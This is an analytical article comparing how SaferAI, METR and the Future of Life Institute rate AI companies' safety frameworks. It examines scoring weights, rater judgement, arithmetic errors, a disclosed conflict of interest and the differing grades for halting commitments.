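The outside benchmark lowers every score. On nine of the 65 criteria, which carry about 13 per cent of the weight, no company scored above 10 per cent. Removing these nine and scaling up the remaining weights would raise Anthropic's score from 34 to about 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard to show how far AI companies are from older industries, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

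The best framework anyone could assemble from existing ones would score 54 per cent in SaferAI's ratings, so Anthropic's 34 per cent is not comparable to a failed exam. Anthropic scores 63 per cent of that achievable total, and Cohere scores 15 per cent. A grid that records only the presence of elements companies already share makes frameworks look better than they are, which is why the same company can score 100 per cent in METR's grid and 18 per cent in SaferAI's.

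### Judgement in the scores

One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but we can't tell from it whether people working separately would have reached the same ones. Differences of opinion could matter a lot in the middle of the table, where six companies score between 16 and 21 per cent. Moving a company up one step on a third of the criteria would add roughly five points.

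The scores for halting show that even a clear rule is hard to apply. Companies are supposed to lose marks for discretionary language. OpenAI commits to halting further development when a model reaches its Critical level, while xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues call xAI's commitment "heavily hedged", yet both companies scored 50 per cent.

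The arithmetic also contains small errors. Three criteria on thresholds and outside changes in risk form a group, with weights of 45, 45 and 10 per cent. Meta's scores of 50, 0 and 25 should give it 25 per cent for the group, but the table lists 33. NVIDIA should have about 6 per cent but is listed at 15. The group makes up only about 5 per cent of the total weight, so no company's overall score is wrong by much more than half a point.

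Another concern is that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then placed it third, as the report discloses. The framework has specific provisions that explain its marks, including annual external audits and a board of named officeholders, but its high score may also partly reflect help from people who know what SaferAI's assessors look for.

These objections are possible because the team published its reasons in more than 100,000 words, about 130 for each score. A company or a sceptical reader can dispute one score and calculate the effect on the total.

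Stelling and colleagues warn that the scores, despite their greater detail, assess whether a framework describes the required processes, which could still be badly designed. The scores therefore don't measure safety. A company could set its capability thresholds far too high and lose no marks, as long as it defined them clearly.

### Letter grades from a panel

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute instead had seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded an advocacy group for AI regulation.

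The framework area has four indicators with the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. Each expert read the evidence, decided how much weight to give each indicator, and gave the whole area one letter grade against what the institute calls absolute standards. The institute then averaged the grades on the American GPA scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Stelling and colleagues, overall | METR's yeses |
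|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 9 |
| Meta | C- | 21% | 9 |
| xAI | D | 16% | 6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Not scored | Not coded |
| Z.ai | D- | Not scored | Not coded |
| DeepSeek | F | Not scored | Not coded |
| Mistral | F | Not scored | Not coded |

The five companies rank in nearly the same order in all three comparisons, except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart in SaferAI's scores. Stelling and colleagues had found that broader assessments put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, because Google DeepMind uses more discretionary language, while other assessments also credit research and reports on individual models.

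The score levels are much harder to compare. Anthropic's B- would be a respectable university grade, unlike its 34 per cent, even though the panel gave the B- to a later policy with weaker promises to pause. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises, and that reviewers thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry.

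The panel could use evidence from outside the frameworks, including model reports, research papers and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, so Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai could get a D- for safety frameworks without having published one. The institute attributes their rating largely to Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek, which operates under the same rules and also has no framework, got an F. The panel presumably gave the other two some credit for their practices, such as Z.ai's incident response arrangements.

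That may be fairer to companies that work under detailed laws and publish little. It also means the grade no longer measures a framework. Two companies that both lack a framework document have different grades, and a reader can't tell from the letter how much of Anthropic's B- comes from its policy rather than its conduct.

Evidence about a company's conduct can also change how assessors judge its framework. METR marked xAI "yes" on halting deployment, and SaferAI gave xAI's halting policy a joint-highest score. The Future of Life Institute, however, concluded that xAI's thresholds have no real force because no procedure connects a breach to a release decision. xAI revised its framework between these assessments, which may explain part of the disagreement.

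The institute keeps the panelists' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely the panel agreed on each company's grade. Google DeepMind's C could come from seven Cs, or from three As, a C and three Fs. The institute could publish the range of grades for each company without naming who gave them.
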